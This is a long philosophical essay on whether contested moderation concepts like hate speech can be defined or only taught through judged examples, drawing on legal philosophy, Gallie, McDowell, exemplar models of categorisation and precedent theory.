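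Hart, an English legal philosopher, took the idea into law. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) points out that Waismann was concerned with language in general and Hart with applying rules. Hart's example was a rule that no one may take a vehicle into the park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or an electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that lawmakers who couldn't foresee such cases hadn't fully settled their aim either. They wanted peace in the park, but until the toy car came up they hadn't decided how much peace to give up for the children's pleasure. An official ruling on the toy car has to make that choice, because reading the rule more closely won't settle it.

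Hate speech changes quickly, so it often produces cases that rule-writers did not foresee. By 2016 antisemites on Twitter were marking the names of Jewish people with triple brackets. Someone who had written a rule against slurs, threats and dehumanising comparisons would probably not have thought of punctuation. Some Jewish users then put the brackets around their own names in protest, so a rule against the brackets would have caught them too.

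Definitions of harassment have similar gaps. Lawmakers who define it by repetition have a single pursuer in mind, and their definition does not make clear whether it is harassment when a thousand strangers each send someone one insulting message without coordinating.

Meta's problem with misinformation, that the truth may change from one minute to the next, is a difficulty in finding out the facts, although it can look like a difficulty in defining the term. If a bridge closes at noon, the statement "the bridge is open" becomes false, but the meaning of "false" stays the same. A company could define misinformation as false statements of fact that are likely to mislead people, and the definition would be equally clear before and after the closure.

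The argument from open texture is the easiest of these to accept, but it proves the least. It applies to gold as much as to hate speech, and chemists manage well with a definition of gold. When a case arises that a definition doesn't cover, the author can revise the definition. Platforms often do this, though usually after harm has occurred.

Open texture also gives no advantage to people who would rather teach by judged examples. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. If that objection is right, a concept without rules may still have boundaries that people drew in other ways, for instance through past decisions. But Hart thought that precedents had an open texture too, so a court that has ruled on cars and bicycles still has to decide about the electric toy.

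The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller raised a harder problem for definitions in his 1958 reply to Hart. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, yet few people would think a ban on vehicles in the park was meant to exclude it. So even when a rule's wording clearly covers a case, the right decision may depend on the rule's purpose. Moderators face the same problem when a history museum posts a Nazi poster. Meta has tried to write part of its rule's purpose down by making an exception for people who quote a slur to condemn it.

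### Gallie's conditions

People can settle some disputes about a word by examining the thing in question. They can test the paint to find out whether a picture is painted in oils, but they may know everything about the picture and still disagree about whether it is a work of art. Gallie (1955), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, proposed a single explanation for this kind of disagreement over an important group of concepts, including art, democracy and social justice. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, an article for medical teachers, calls disagreement over these concepts "a defining feature, not a defect".

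Gallie did not mean every concept that people argue about. He set seven conditions, and hate speech meets only some of them.

| Gallie's condition | Hate speech | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The concept credits something with value | People use it to condemn | Only if condemning counts |
| What people value is a complex whole | Target, content, speaker, intent and effect all matter | Yes |
| People can rank the parts differently | The Rabat test stresses intent; Matsuda stressed the oppression of the target group | Yes |
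| Changing circumstances can modify it unpredictably | Use has spread far beyond racist insults | Yes |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | The Oversight Board's members do; people who speak of "so-called hate speech" may not | Partly |
| All sides acknowledge one original exemplar | Matsuda's examples, which most people have never read | Doubtful |
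| Competition plausibly sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved | There is no achievement to sustain | Not as Gallie wrote it |

Gallie's first condition, that the concept expresses approval, is probably the easiest to relax. The political theorist Michael Freeden has argued that people can contest words of disapproval just as they contest words of praise, and nothing in Gallie's reasoning about complexity and ranking seems to depend on approval. The last condition would need a similar change, so that the competition improves people's understanding of a wrong. Facebook amended its rules after a public outcry over how they treated black children and white men, which gives this some support.

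Gallie's exemplar condition matters more. *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) treats it as the key to the theory, and says that many interpreters of Gallie downplay or dismiss it. Without an agreed case, nothing shows that the two sides are arguing about the same concept. Hate speech has such cases, even if few people could trace them to 1989. One of Matsuda's, as Brown describes it, was a noose that white workers left in the work area of an African-American colleague. Probably everyone who uses the term would accept this as hate speech, but people draw different lessons from it, and each side can claim to follow the example. Matsuda thought that the history of oppression mattered, and she read an angry, hateful poem by a member of a subjugated group as a victim's struggle against racism. Others think that racial hostility matters, and would include a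 black person insulting someone as a "white devil".

Harassment meets fewer of the conditions. Gallie's word "essentially" refers to disagreement about the core of a concept, but people who argue about how many unanswered messages are too many usually agree that stalking is harassment. Disputes about misinformation are often like the dispute over whether a picture is painted in oils, which evidence can settle. They become more like the dispute over whether the picture is a work of art when someone publishes accurate but selective crime figures, because people then have to decide how much context an honest speaker should give.

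The term "hate speech" is less than forty years old, so it is too early to tell whether people will agree on what it means. People have argued about democracy for more than two thousand years, which makes it more plausible that they will never agree on its meaning.

### Two concepts under one word

A long dispute may also mean that people are using one word for two things. Gallie listed this as a possible outcome of the argument about art. The test is to give each thing its own name and see whether the argument stops. Suppose people agree to say "racial abuse" for any hostile speech about someone's race, and "oppressive speech" for speech that helps to keep a disadvantaged group down. The "white devil" insult is then racial abuse but not oppressive speech, and both sides can accept this.

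They would still disagree about which of the two a platform should remove, so the new words would settle the argument about meaning but not the one about policy. Brown's explanation is that people expect the term "hate speech" to serve several purposes, including identifying speech that harms disadvantaged people and identifying speech that divides society. The "white devil" insult matters much more for the second purpose than for the first. If Brown is right, someone who wants a single definition must first decide which purpose is more important, and studying the word will not settle that.

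Gallie's account requires hate speech to be one concept with competing uses, but Brown claims the term has several related meanings. Anyone who accepts both accounts, as the encyclopedia seems to, needs to explain how both can be true of the same term.

### McDowell on evaluation and pattern

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that if someone wrote down what virtue requires as a set of rules, however thoughtfully, cases would turn up in which applying the rules mechanically would seem wrong to that same person. He called moral views that rules can't fully capture uncodifiable. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), he gave a reason why evaluative words might behave this way. The things such a word applies to may have nothing in common except that people who share a certain concern see them as alike.

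Suppose someone who doesn't understand why hateful speech hurts people receives ten thousand posts, each with a verdict and a neutral description of its words, speaker, audience and date. If McDowell is right, this person may find no pattern in the descriptions that would let them judge the next post reliably. Someone who understands why the first posts were degrading could judge it without difficulty. On McDowell's view, the verdicts still depend on the facts, so two posts alike in every descriptive respect, including their circumstances, must get the same verdict. But this does not guarantee a pattern that anyone could state in neutral terms.

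Two of Facebook's rules seem to support McDowell's view. One banned calling migrants "filth" but allowed "filthy", and the other protected white men but not black children. Both rules relied on features that anyone could check, but their results did not match the concern behind them. A defender of written definitions can reply that these were bad rules and that Facebook improved at least one of them. Examples of bad rules do not prove that a good one is impossible. Critics of McDowell add that people learn contested concepts from a limited number of cases, so they must have picked up some pattern.

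A code that defines harassment can keep growing. Weekly letters from a former husband may be harassment even if every letter is polite, while weekly letters from a grandmother are not. The code could include the condition that the recipient has asked the sender to stop. That would also cover a reporter who keeps asking a minister about missing money, so the code needs an exception for the press, and then a limit to the exception for reporters who turn up at the minister's children's school. Each addition is sensible, but McDowell claims that the person making them relies throughout on an understanding of what is wrong with harassment, and that the additions would never replace it.

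His argument is weakest when applied to misinformation. A person who doesn't care about lies could still find out whether the bridge was open. Value judgments come in with words like "harmful" and "misleading", which companies and researchers add because they don't want to pursue every false statement.

McDowell's argument also applies only to definitions in neutral terms. The Supreme Court of Canada's definition instead relies on "detestation" and "vilification", and Facebook's on "statements of inferiority". McDowell doesn't give reason to think that such definitions must be incorrect, only that they work just for readers who already understand the kind of wrong involved. Most human moderators understand it to some degree.

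### Stipulation, and what the arguments prove

A legislature can stipulate what a word will mean, whatever its ordinary use. Wittgenstein's example was the pace, which people used as a measure of length long before anyone fixed it at 75 centimetres. The stipulation makes the measure exact without describing how long people's paces are. In England, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions when one person is the target. A single incident can be harassment in the ordinary sense, but courts can check the statutory requirement by counting occasions.

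People still judge a stipulated definition by the ordinary concept. Readers of Facebook's training slide who thought "white men" was the wrong answer were appalled by the correct application of Facebook's rule. Choosing a boundary for hate speech also leaves some people worse off, unlike choosing 75 centimetres. If the rule covers insults to any race, some black users lose posts about racism, and if it covers only oppressed groups, some white users have to put up with abuse.

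| Argument | What it rules out, if sound | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Family resemblance (Wittgenstein, Brown) | One common feature that explains the ordinary word | A list joined by "or"; a narrow definition for one purpose |
| Open texture (Waismann, Hart) | A definition, or set of precedents, that settles every future case | A definition that someone keeps up to date |
| Essential contestability (Gallie) | A definition that all sides accept as fair | A definition that one side can defend with good reasons |
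| Uncodifiability (McDowell) | A correct definition in purely neutral terms | A definition that uses evaluative words |

None of the four arguments shows that a platform or a parliament cannot write a workable definition for its own purpose. Brown and McDowell come closest to showing that a definition is impossible, Brown for the ordinary term "hate speech" and McDowell for any wording that a reader could apply without understanding what is wrong with such speech. McDowell's conclusion is more damaging to defenders of written rules, who want exactly that kind of wording for moderators with seconds to decide, but it is also harder to establish. Waismann and Hart show that defining is never finished. Gallie's argument, together with the competing jobs that Brown describes, supports the more modest claim that no definition of hate speech is neutral. That claim holds even if hate speech fails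 some of Gallie's conditions, since it requires only that reasonable people rank the parts of the concept differently and that the ranking changes the verdict.

Misinformation is a partial exception. A rule against false statements that anyone can check might be correct and close to neutral. But it would miss accurate statistics that mislead, and someone would still have to choose which false statements to check.

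## The case for teaching by judged examples

If a written definition of hate speech leaves out something that moderators need to know, a platform can show them past decisions as well, or instead. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. People can judge cases that they cannot define.
2. People who disagree about principles can often agree about cases.
3. A verdict on a whole case preserves details that a definition drops.
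4. Judged examples therefore convey the concept better than a definition does, or are the only thing that conveys it.

The fourth step contains two claims. The weak claim is that people who study judged examples apply the concept better than people who only read a definition. A platform could accept this and still publish a definition. The strong claim is that only judged examples convey the concept, and that a definition is at best a reminder for people who have already learned it from cases. Much of the evidence for the weak claim is irrelevant to the strong one.

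### Stewart and the film

In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Ohio could punish Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager, for showing Louis Malle's film *The Lovers*. Justice Potter Stewart thought that the Constitution allowed states to ban only hard-core pornography. He declined to define that term and doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly. But he wrote "I know it when I see it", and concluded that the film was not hard-core pornography.

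The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) made the more general point in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that people can know something without being able to explain exactly why. They know that dropped objects fall and that snow melts, and they may know in the same way that slavery is wrong.

The comparison makes Stewart's verdict seem easier to check than it was. Anyone can drop a plate and watch it fall, but his verdict could be checked only against other people's opinions of the film, and three of the nine justices voted to uphold the conviction.

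In *Defining Hate Speech* (2016), Andrew Sellars observed that Stewart's remark suits hate speech less well than it suits obscenity. There is good reason to agree, because Stewart could see how explicit the film was by watching it, while someone who comes across a Jewish name in triple brackets sees only punctuation unless they know who uses the brackets and why. Jewish users probably recognised the insult long before most moderators did, and a moderator who didn't know what the brackets meant could have read the post carefully and found nothing wrong.

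Stewart was also writing about recognition, whereas the argument for judged examples is about teaching. His readers learned that one film was not hard-core pornography, but they learned little that would help a cinema manager in Ohio judge the next one.

### Agreeing on the outcome

Six justices voted for Jacobellis, but for different reasons. William Brennan, joined by Arthur Goldberg, applied a national standard and found the film was not obscene. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought no state could punish anyone for showing a film. Stewart had his own reason, and Byron White gave none.

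Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. People agree on an outcome, and perhaps on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on the principle behind it. They may all want to protect endangered species, for instance, some because they think humans have duties to nature, others because they worry about ecological stability, and others because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Similarly, people who define hate speech differently can all condemn the noose in Matsuda's example.

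Sunstein sees several advantages in stopping there. Busy people can decide cases without first settling a philosophical argument. The losers lose "a decision, but not the world", because nobody has rejected their deepest convictions. The category can also change, since no general theory has fixed it. If Meta removed a post because it resembled an earlier one, the user wouldn't have to accept any theory of equality Meta might hold.

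One of Sunstein's examples shows how close relying on judged examples can come to writing rules. The US Sentencing Commission had to produce guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged it to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but there was no evidence linking fine differences in punishment to crime prevention. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. Sunstein concedes that these rules, drawn from earlier judges' decisions, may reflect those judges' ignorance or prejudice.

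However, people don't always agree more easily about cases than about principles. Sunstein also describes people who share a principle but disagree about what follows from it, as when they favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. The Oversight Board's members shared the human rights standard but disagreed about how it applied to the German post.

Rules can also rest on incompletely theorised agreements. People with no common theory of punishment can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour and agree that Jones broke it. The second step of the argument therefore gives platforms a good reason to avoid disputes about first principles, but it favours examples over definitions only where people agree more readily about posts than about wording. That may be true of the noose but not of the German post.

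### Details that wording leaves out

Sunstein thinks a general theory of a large subject, such as free speech, is usually too crude for the variety of things people value in it. Chen and Zhang (2023) make a more practical version of this argument in *Case Law Grounding*. They are computer scientists at the University of Washington who study judgments about socially constructed concepts, including how online communities moderate comments.

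Chen and Zhang argue that it is difficult to decide how detailed rules for contested concepts should be. People interpret general rules differently and edge cases stay unresolved, while specific rules become too complex to use. Newcomers to Wikipedia struggle with its many policy pages, and annotators overlook guidelines when there are too many. They mention internal Facebook manuals, leaked in 2017, that ran to more than 1,400 pages.

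Their remedy comes from courts that follow precedent. A past decision reflects criteria that nobody has had to write down, and a judge can ask whether the new case is like the old one, which is a narrower question than whether a comment is an "attack". In their procedure, software finds past cases whose text resembles the new one, and a person or a language model marks each as a precedent or as not applicable. The verdicts on the chosen precedents determine the new verdict. In most of the groups they tested, this matched the reference labels more often than written rules did.

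One of their sources of cases is a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum has guidelines, but the answer can depend on who had promised what to whom, or on what happened at a wedding the year before. Nobody could list all such details in advance, but someone reading about a past quarrel sees the ones it involved.

Chen and Zhang start close to the strong claim and end with the weak one. In the 2025 version of the paper, they write that it can be "difficult (or even impossible)" to formalise the criteria for social concepts accurately, but they still expect communities to combine cases with rules, each making up for what the other lacks. This is the right conclusion, because even if every set of rules loses something, a collection of cases may lose something too.

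If a platform keeps only the text of the posts it has judged, its examples leave out the speaker's standing with the audience and the political situation at the time. The Rabat test requires a court to consider both, so in that respect the written test covers more than the judged examples do. Anyone who records a case has to decide which details to include.

### Building a collection of cases

Examples are most useful when someone chooses them with the learner in mind. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for doing this to guide how AI systems respond to requests for legal advice. It traces the idea to the common law and to casuistry, a tradition in which theologians and lawyers from the 14th to the 17th century worked out moral questions from the circumstances of particular cases.

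The method has four stages. Feng and colleagues first collected 33 legal questions, many from Reddit. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data and wanted a legal strategy. The researchers then held six workshops with 20 legal experts, who discussed what would affect their view of a good response. For the game company, it mattered where the company operated, whether children played its games and what data its advertisers collected.

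In the third stage, a language model wrote variations on each question. In one version of the game company's question, the advertisers collected no data; in another, they collected data but didn't share it; and in a third, they shared it with the company. Finally, members of the public were to rate how appropriate and how harmful possible responses were, ranging from a refusal to detailed advice.

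The third stage is the most useful one for hate speech, because a few verdicts on nearly identical posts can convey more about the boundary than many verdicts on unrelated ones. Suppose a moderator knows only the verdict on the German post, and the trainer then shows three altered versions with their verdicts: one about "some" immigrants, one about pickpockets, and one published a year before any election. If the verdict changes only for the first, the moderator learns that the word "some" matters and that, at least in this case, the type of crime and the date do not.

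The experts' list of what matters is a written statement of relevant features, much like the components into which researchers have divided hate speech, so the repository depends on a partial definition from the second stage onwards. This doesn't undermine the weak claim, and Feng and colleagues present cases as a complement to written principles. It would be a problem for anyone using their method as a model of teaching without definitions.

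### From one verdict to the next

A past verdict helps a moderator only if it bears on the next post. Sunstein divided this kind of reasoning into five steps in *Analogical Reasoning* (2021). Applied to the German post and the imagined one about pickpocketing specialists, they are:

1. The first post has certain features: a sarcastic formula, immigrants as its target and an accusation of rape.
2. The second post shares the formula and the target but makes a different accusation.
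3. The Oversight Board decided that the first post should come down.
4. Some principle explains that decision.
5. If the principle also covers the second post, that post should come down too.

The fourth step is the difficult one, but Sunstein thinks that incompletely theorised agreements often make it manageable, because the principle can be narrow. The principle "Sarcastic claims that immigrants are criminals count as attacks" would be enough, and people with different views of equality could accept it.

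But a narrow principle of this kind is a small written definition. If moderators need one before they can use an example, the strong claim is hard to defend. Its defenders can reply that people notice the resemblance first and look for a principle afterwards, if at all. *Analogy Expertise and Experience*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, describes a similar order in the traditional view of legal reasoning, where the first step is to recognise a relevant similarity between the old facts and the new ones.

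The strong claim depends heavily on whether people can see the resemblance between cases without first knowing the principle. If they can, verdicts might be enough to teach them the concept. Otherwise, an example teaches only those who already have the principle or can guess it.

### Remembered cases and similarity

In psychology, exemplar theory describes how someone could learn a category without any principle. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed it in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky generalized it in 1986. According to the theory, people remember individual cases together with their categories, rather than working out a definition or forming an idea of the typical member. They compare a new item with the remembered cases and tend to put it in the category whose members it resembles most.

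The model treats each remembered case as lying at some distance from the new item. A distance of 0 means that the two are identical. Similarity falls quickly as distance grows:

similarity = exp(−distance)

This gives a similarity of 1 at distance 0, about 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. The probability that a person assigns the new item to a category is that category's share of the total similarity. For a moderator deciding whether to remove a post, this is:

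P(remove) = similarity to removed posts / similarity to all remembered posts

Suppose the moderator remembers four posts.

| Remembered post | Verdict | Distance from the new post | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | removed | 1 | 0.368 |
| Second | removed | 2 | 0.135 |
| Third | kept | 2 | 0.135 |
| Fourth | kept | 3 | 0.050 |

The removed posts have a total similarity of 0.503 and the kept posts 0.185. The chance of "remove" is 0.503 / (0.503 + 0.185), or 73%. The nearest post alone supplies more than half of the total.

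If the moderator then learns of one more post, also at distance 1, that an appeals body has restored, the kept posts' similarity rises to 0.553 and the chance of "remove" drops to 48%. The boundary moves without anyone rewriting a rule. This could help when the use of a word changes quickly, but it also means one badly judged post can do a lot of damage.

Medin and Schaffer tested their exemplar model against the view that people compare new items with a typical member of each category. They taught people two small categories of items that varied in four features. One item was close to its category's typical member but differed by only one feature from two items in the other category. A second item was less typical, but it differed by only one feature from two items in its own category and by more from every item in the other. People learned the second item more easily, as the exemplar model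 predicts.

The model does not require all members to share a feature, so it can handle a family like Elmer and Jack's, in which the two are connected only through their relatives. It also describes the kind of learner the strong claim requires, one who can judge a new case after being given other cases and their verdicts.

But laboratory categories are much simpler than hate speech. Medin and Schaffer chose the four features, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features of a Facebook post. The worked example gave the distances, but in Nosofsky's full model they depend on how much attention a person pays to each feature, and people can learn to shift that attention. A moderator who attends mainly to the type of crime will place the pickpocket post far from the German one, while a moderator who attends to the target will place it close by. Critics of teaching by examples argue that choosing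 which features to attend to brings back a definition.

Psychologists also disagree about how much of ordinary learning the model explains. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares legal theory with methods of guiding AI systems, describes the debate between definition-based and example-based accounts of concepts as ongoing. In 1994, Nosofsky himself and two colleagues proposed another model, in which people form a simple rule and memorise the exceptions to it, and it accounted for many of the same results. Exemplar theory therefore makes it plausible that people can learn some categories from examples alone, but it does not show that they learn contested ones only that way.

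### What remains of "only"

The strong claim, that contested concepts can only be taught by examples, is false if taken literally. Someone who doesn't know the word "libel" can look it up, read that it means a published false statement that damages a person's reputation, and recognise many cases. A reader of England's harassment statute learns that one incident against one person isn't enough. And a colleague can explain in a sentence what the triple brackets mean, which a moderator might not learn from dozens of bracketed names marked "remove".

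People who learn from examples also rely on what they already know. To understand the verdict on the German post, a moderator has to know what "specialist" means, notice that it is used sarcastically, and know that rape is a grave crime. The moderator learned some of this from explanations. Caputo makes a similar point about language models, which use their existing understanding of justice when they study a set of just decisions. Comparing learners who get a definition with learners who get examples therefore never tests examples alone.

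H. L. A. Hart described a father who tries to teach his son to take off his hat in church by doing it himself. As Caputo explains, Hart thought this insufficient because the boy cannot tell which features of the act to copy. He may wonder whether he has to use the same hand or put the hat in the same place. One sentence of explanation would settle this, but the boy would probably also work it out after watching a few other men. The example therefore counts less against the weak claim, which allows for many cases and an occasional word of correction.

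After *Jacobellis*, the Supreme Court came close to teaching by verdicts alone. From 1967 it often overturned obscenity convictions in a line or two when at least five justices, each applying his own test, thought the material was protected. By 1973 it had done so in at least 31 cases. Brennan complained that this settled each case but gave other courts and the public very little guidance, and that year the majority adopted a three-part test. This counts against the strong claim, but not decisively, because the short rulings usually didn't describe the books or films, so most readers couldn't tell what had been judged.

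Defenders of the strong claim can still point out that every chain of definitions eventually reaches words that people learned by hearing others use them, so examples are necessary somewhere. But this doesn't show that moderators need a file of judged posts, because it is as true of "triangle" as of "hate speech", and most moderators learned what an insult is in childhood.

The argument for teaching by judged examples is stronger for cases that nobody has yet decided. An official who rules on whether Hart's electric toy car is a "vehicle" settles part of that word's boundary, so the verdict has to come before the rule. Afterwards someone can usually write the verdict down, and people who never saw the toy car can learn from the amended rule. Sometimes, though, the people who decide cannot agree on a reason to write down. That happened with *The Lovers*, and cinema managers who wanted to know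 what the six justices had jointly decided had only the film and the verdict to go on.

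## The case that examples carry hidden definitions

Critics of teaching by examples argue that a file of judged posts contains a hidden definition, a criterion that nobody has stated but that the examples imply. Somebody had to pick the posts, judge them and record them, they say, and these decisions together make up the definition. If the critics are right, a platform that replaces its written policy with past verdicts still has a policy, but users can't read it and nobody can amend one clause of it, the way Facebook eventually amended its rule on black children and white men.

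A definition can enter a set of examples at five points. Suppose a trainer wants to show new moderators the German post about "gang rape specialists", which Meta left up but a majority of the Oversight Board ordered removed.

| Point of entry | What someone has to settle | In the case of the German post |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | Which posts go into the file | Whether milder posts about immigrants go in beside it |
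| Judges | Whose verdict counts | Meta's or the Board's |
| Description | What the file records about each post | Whether it mentions the coming election |
| Similarity | Which resemblances carry the verdict over to a new post | The sarcasm, the target or the type of crime |
| Learner's beliefs | What moderators take for granted before they see any example | Whether they hear "specialists" as sarcastic |

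### Who chooses and who judges

In *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech*, the opening chapter of their 2023 book *Hate Speech Frontiers*, Alexander Brown and Adriana Sinclair describe a researcher who studies news stories to learn what hate speech means in law. If the researcher collects every story that uses the term, many will concern speech that is offensive but legal, because journalists switch between the legal and everyday senses. If the researcher keeps only stories about hate speech legislation, he or she must already have a view of which laws count as hate speech laws, and the collection may simply confirm that view.

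Trainers who collect posts are in the same position. If they search for slurs, they will miss the German post, which contains none, and moderators who study the file may conclude that hate speech is a matter of vocabulary. The choice of permitted posts matters too, because if every post about immigrants in the file is marked "remove", a moderator can't tell whether the problem is attacking immigrants or mentioning them. Readers may even treat the examples in a written definition as its operative part, as many have done with a widely used definition of antisemitism.

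The choice of judges matters too. Brown and Sinclair report a 1987 study in which Preston and Stanley asked 164 American college students for the worst thing a man can call a woman. The most common answer was "bitch", but men were likely to say "lesbian", while women chose words such as "bitch" or "mean". The study is old and concerned insults rather than hate speech, but a trainer who had asked only the men would have formed a different idea of the worst case.

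A platform might prefer to let the targets of speech judge whether it is hateful. Brown and Sinclair distinguish strongly and weakly subjective definitions of this kind. A strongly subjective definition counts as hate speech whatever the targets would call hate speech. A weakly subjective one sets fixed criteria, such as whether the words are degrading, and gives priority to the targets' view of whether a post meets them. Opponents of the strong version say that it gives the targets a veto over speech they dislike, and opponents of the weak version doubt that all members of a group understand degradation alike. Relying on generally accepted norms instead also has critics, who point out that most people treat racial slurs as taboo but insults to fat people as ordinary rudeness. If a platform has only members of the targeted group label its posts and doesn't ask for their reasons, it has adopted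 something close to the strongly subjective definition, even if it never writes that definition down.

### What the record leaves out

The Oversight Board once reviewed a Burmese post containing the word "ta-yote", which can mean either China or the Chinese people. Facebook took it to refer at least partly to the people, because the user hadn't clearly indicated the state, and removed the post as hate speech. The Board concluded from the context that the user was attacking the Chinese state. Someone who files this case for training has to describe it in a language the moderators read, and moderators would learn very different things from "attack on China, allowed" and "attack on the Chinese, allowed".

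Even a neutral record can mislead if it omits relevant facts. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) give an example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, their contribution to a debate about whether morality has principles. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that the act was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decide it was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again. A trainer who recorded only the promise and the life saved would have a true example that taught the wrong lesson.

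### Goodman on similarity

Even if nobody disputes the cases, the judges or the descriptions, moderators still have to decide which new posts resemble the old ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1970 that calling two things similar is empty until someone says in what respect. He gave the example of baggage at an airport. A spectator may notice its shape and colour, while the pilot cares more about its weight, and the passenger about its destination and owner. Which pieces are most alike depends on who is comparing them, and when.

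Counting shared properties does not get around this. Goodman treated a property as the group of things that have it, and on that view any two things have as many properties in common as any other two. Take four posts, A, B, C and D. A and B belong together to four possible groups: the pair alone, the pair with C, the pair with D, and all four posts. C and D also belong together to four groups, and so does every other pair. In general, if there are n posts, any two of them share

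2^(n − 2)

groups. So no two posts are more alike than any others unless some properties count for more. It is natural to protest that "posts that call immigrants criminals" is a real property and that an arbitrary pair of posts is not. Goodman's answer was that the importance of a property changes with every shift of context or interest.

Psychologists have since made similarity more respectable than he thought it could be. In 1977 Amos Tversky proposed that people judge how similar a is to b roughly as follows:

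similarity of a to b = θ × (features they share) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has)

Because α and β can differ, the formula allows for the finding that people judge North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea. A model based on ordinary distance cannot explain that, since a distance is the same in both directions. So Goodman was wrong if he meant that nobody could give a precise account of similarity. But Tversky's formula can't be applied until someone chooses the features and decides how much each matters, and people disagree about those choices for hate speech. Later experiments by Douglas Medin and colleagues suggest that people often decide which respect is relevant while comparing two things, not beforehand. This gives some support to teaching by examples, since moderators wouldn't need a fixed list of features in their heads. However, two moderators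 could pick different respects for the same pair of posts.

### Changing one weight

Much depends on such choices in the exemplar model of category learning, in which a moderator compares a new post with remembered ones. In the worked example, the new post was at distances 1 and 2 from two removed posts and 2 and 3 from two that stayed up, and the model gave a 73% chance of removal.

Let the new post be the imagined one about pickpocketing specialists, and let two features make up the distances: whom a post attacks, and how grave a crime it alleges. Burglary is one step graver than pickpocketing, and rape is two. Football fans are two steps away from immigrants as a target. Then

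distance = (target weight × difference in target) + (crime weight × difference in crime)

| Remembered post | Verdict | Difference in target | Difference in crime | Distance if both weights are 1 | Distance if the crime weight is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants as burglars | removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Immigrants as rapists | removed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Football fans as pickpockets | kept | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
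| Football fans as burglars | kept | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

With both weights at 1, the distances and the 73% chance of removal are the same as before. If the moderator cares three times as much about the crime, the removed posts have a total similarity of 0.052 and the kept posts 0.142. The chance of removal falls to 0.052 / (0.052 + 0.142), or 27%. At a crime weight of 2, the chance is exactly 50%. The posts, their verdicts and their descriptions are the same throughout.

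Advocates of examples can answer that moderators also learn the weights from the examples. In this file, the target perfectly separates the removed posts from the kept ones, so an attentive moderator should learn to give it more weight. That answer works for this file, but it fails when two features separate the verdicts equally well, for instance if every removed post both attacks immigrants and alleges a grave crime.

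### Rules that fit the same verdicts

Suppose a platform trains its moderators on 500 posts it has already judged, and every post it removed attacks a minority. One moderator infers that the platform bans attacks based on a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Another infers that it bans attacks on minorities. They agree about all 500 posts and get the same marks in training, but they would disagree about a post that calls white people devils in a country where most people are white.

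The platform can add such a post, with its verdict, and settle that question, but many rules will still fit the examples. If posts differ in five yes-or-no features, there are 32 kinds of post, and a rule is any way of assigning "remove" or "keep" to each kind. That makes 2^32 possible rules, more than four billion. Verdicts on 20 of the 32 kinds still leave 2^12, or 4,096, rules that fit. Most of these are absurd and nobody would think of them, but they all agree with the verdicts, so only the moderators' idea of a sensible rule excludes them.

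The philosopher Saul Kripke made a similar point about addition in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. This person's past sums all fit addition, but they also fit an operation Kripke called "quus", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asked what makes it true that the person meant "plus" all along, so that the answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5.

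In principle, this puzzle applies to written definitions too. If the person explains addition in terms of counting, a sceptic can ask what they meant by "counting", and if a platform writes "protected characteristic", moderators have to understand those words from earlier uses. Written rules do have a practical advantage. One sentence saying that the policy also protects majorities would remove the misunderstanding that moderators are most likely to have, whereas a trainer who relies on examples has to think of the right post to include.

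In everyday life people don't hesitate between "plus" and "quus", because they come to the examples with expectations. Goodman raised the question earlier with emeralds. Call an emerald "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined by then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet we expect the next one to be green. Quine (1969) thought we intuitively expect this because green emeralds resemble one another, whereas a green emerald and a blue one could both be grue. He also called the scientific standing of such a general notion of similarity dubious.

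Nearly everyone shares the expectation about emeralds, but people have no shared expectation about hate speech. Those who share Mari Matsuda's view will read the 500 posts as a ban on attacking minorities, and her opponents will read them as a ban on attacking minorities or majorities. Neither rule is eccentric in the way "quus" is, so we can't choose between them by common sense. A language model also has a concept of hate speech from its training before it sees the examples.

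### A precedent with and without its reason

Adding the reason for each verdict narrows the choice. The philosopher John Horty has worked out how much it does so in the courts, where earlier decisions bind later ones. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, Horty (2011) described the problem as how decisions in particular cases generalise to constrain later courts while leaving them some freedom. Mullins (2026) sets out Horty's solution formally in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*.

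In Horty's model a case consists of facts, an outcome and the reason the court gave. The facts are a list of factors, each of which favours one side. Applied to moderation, the factors might be:

- r1: the post insults a group (favours removal)
- r2: the post makes a dehumanising comparison (favours removal)
- k1: the author belongs to the group (favours keeping)
- k2: the author quotes the words in order to condemn them (favours keeping)

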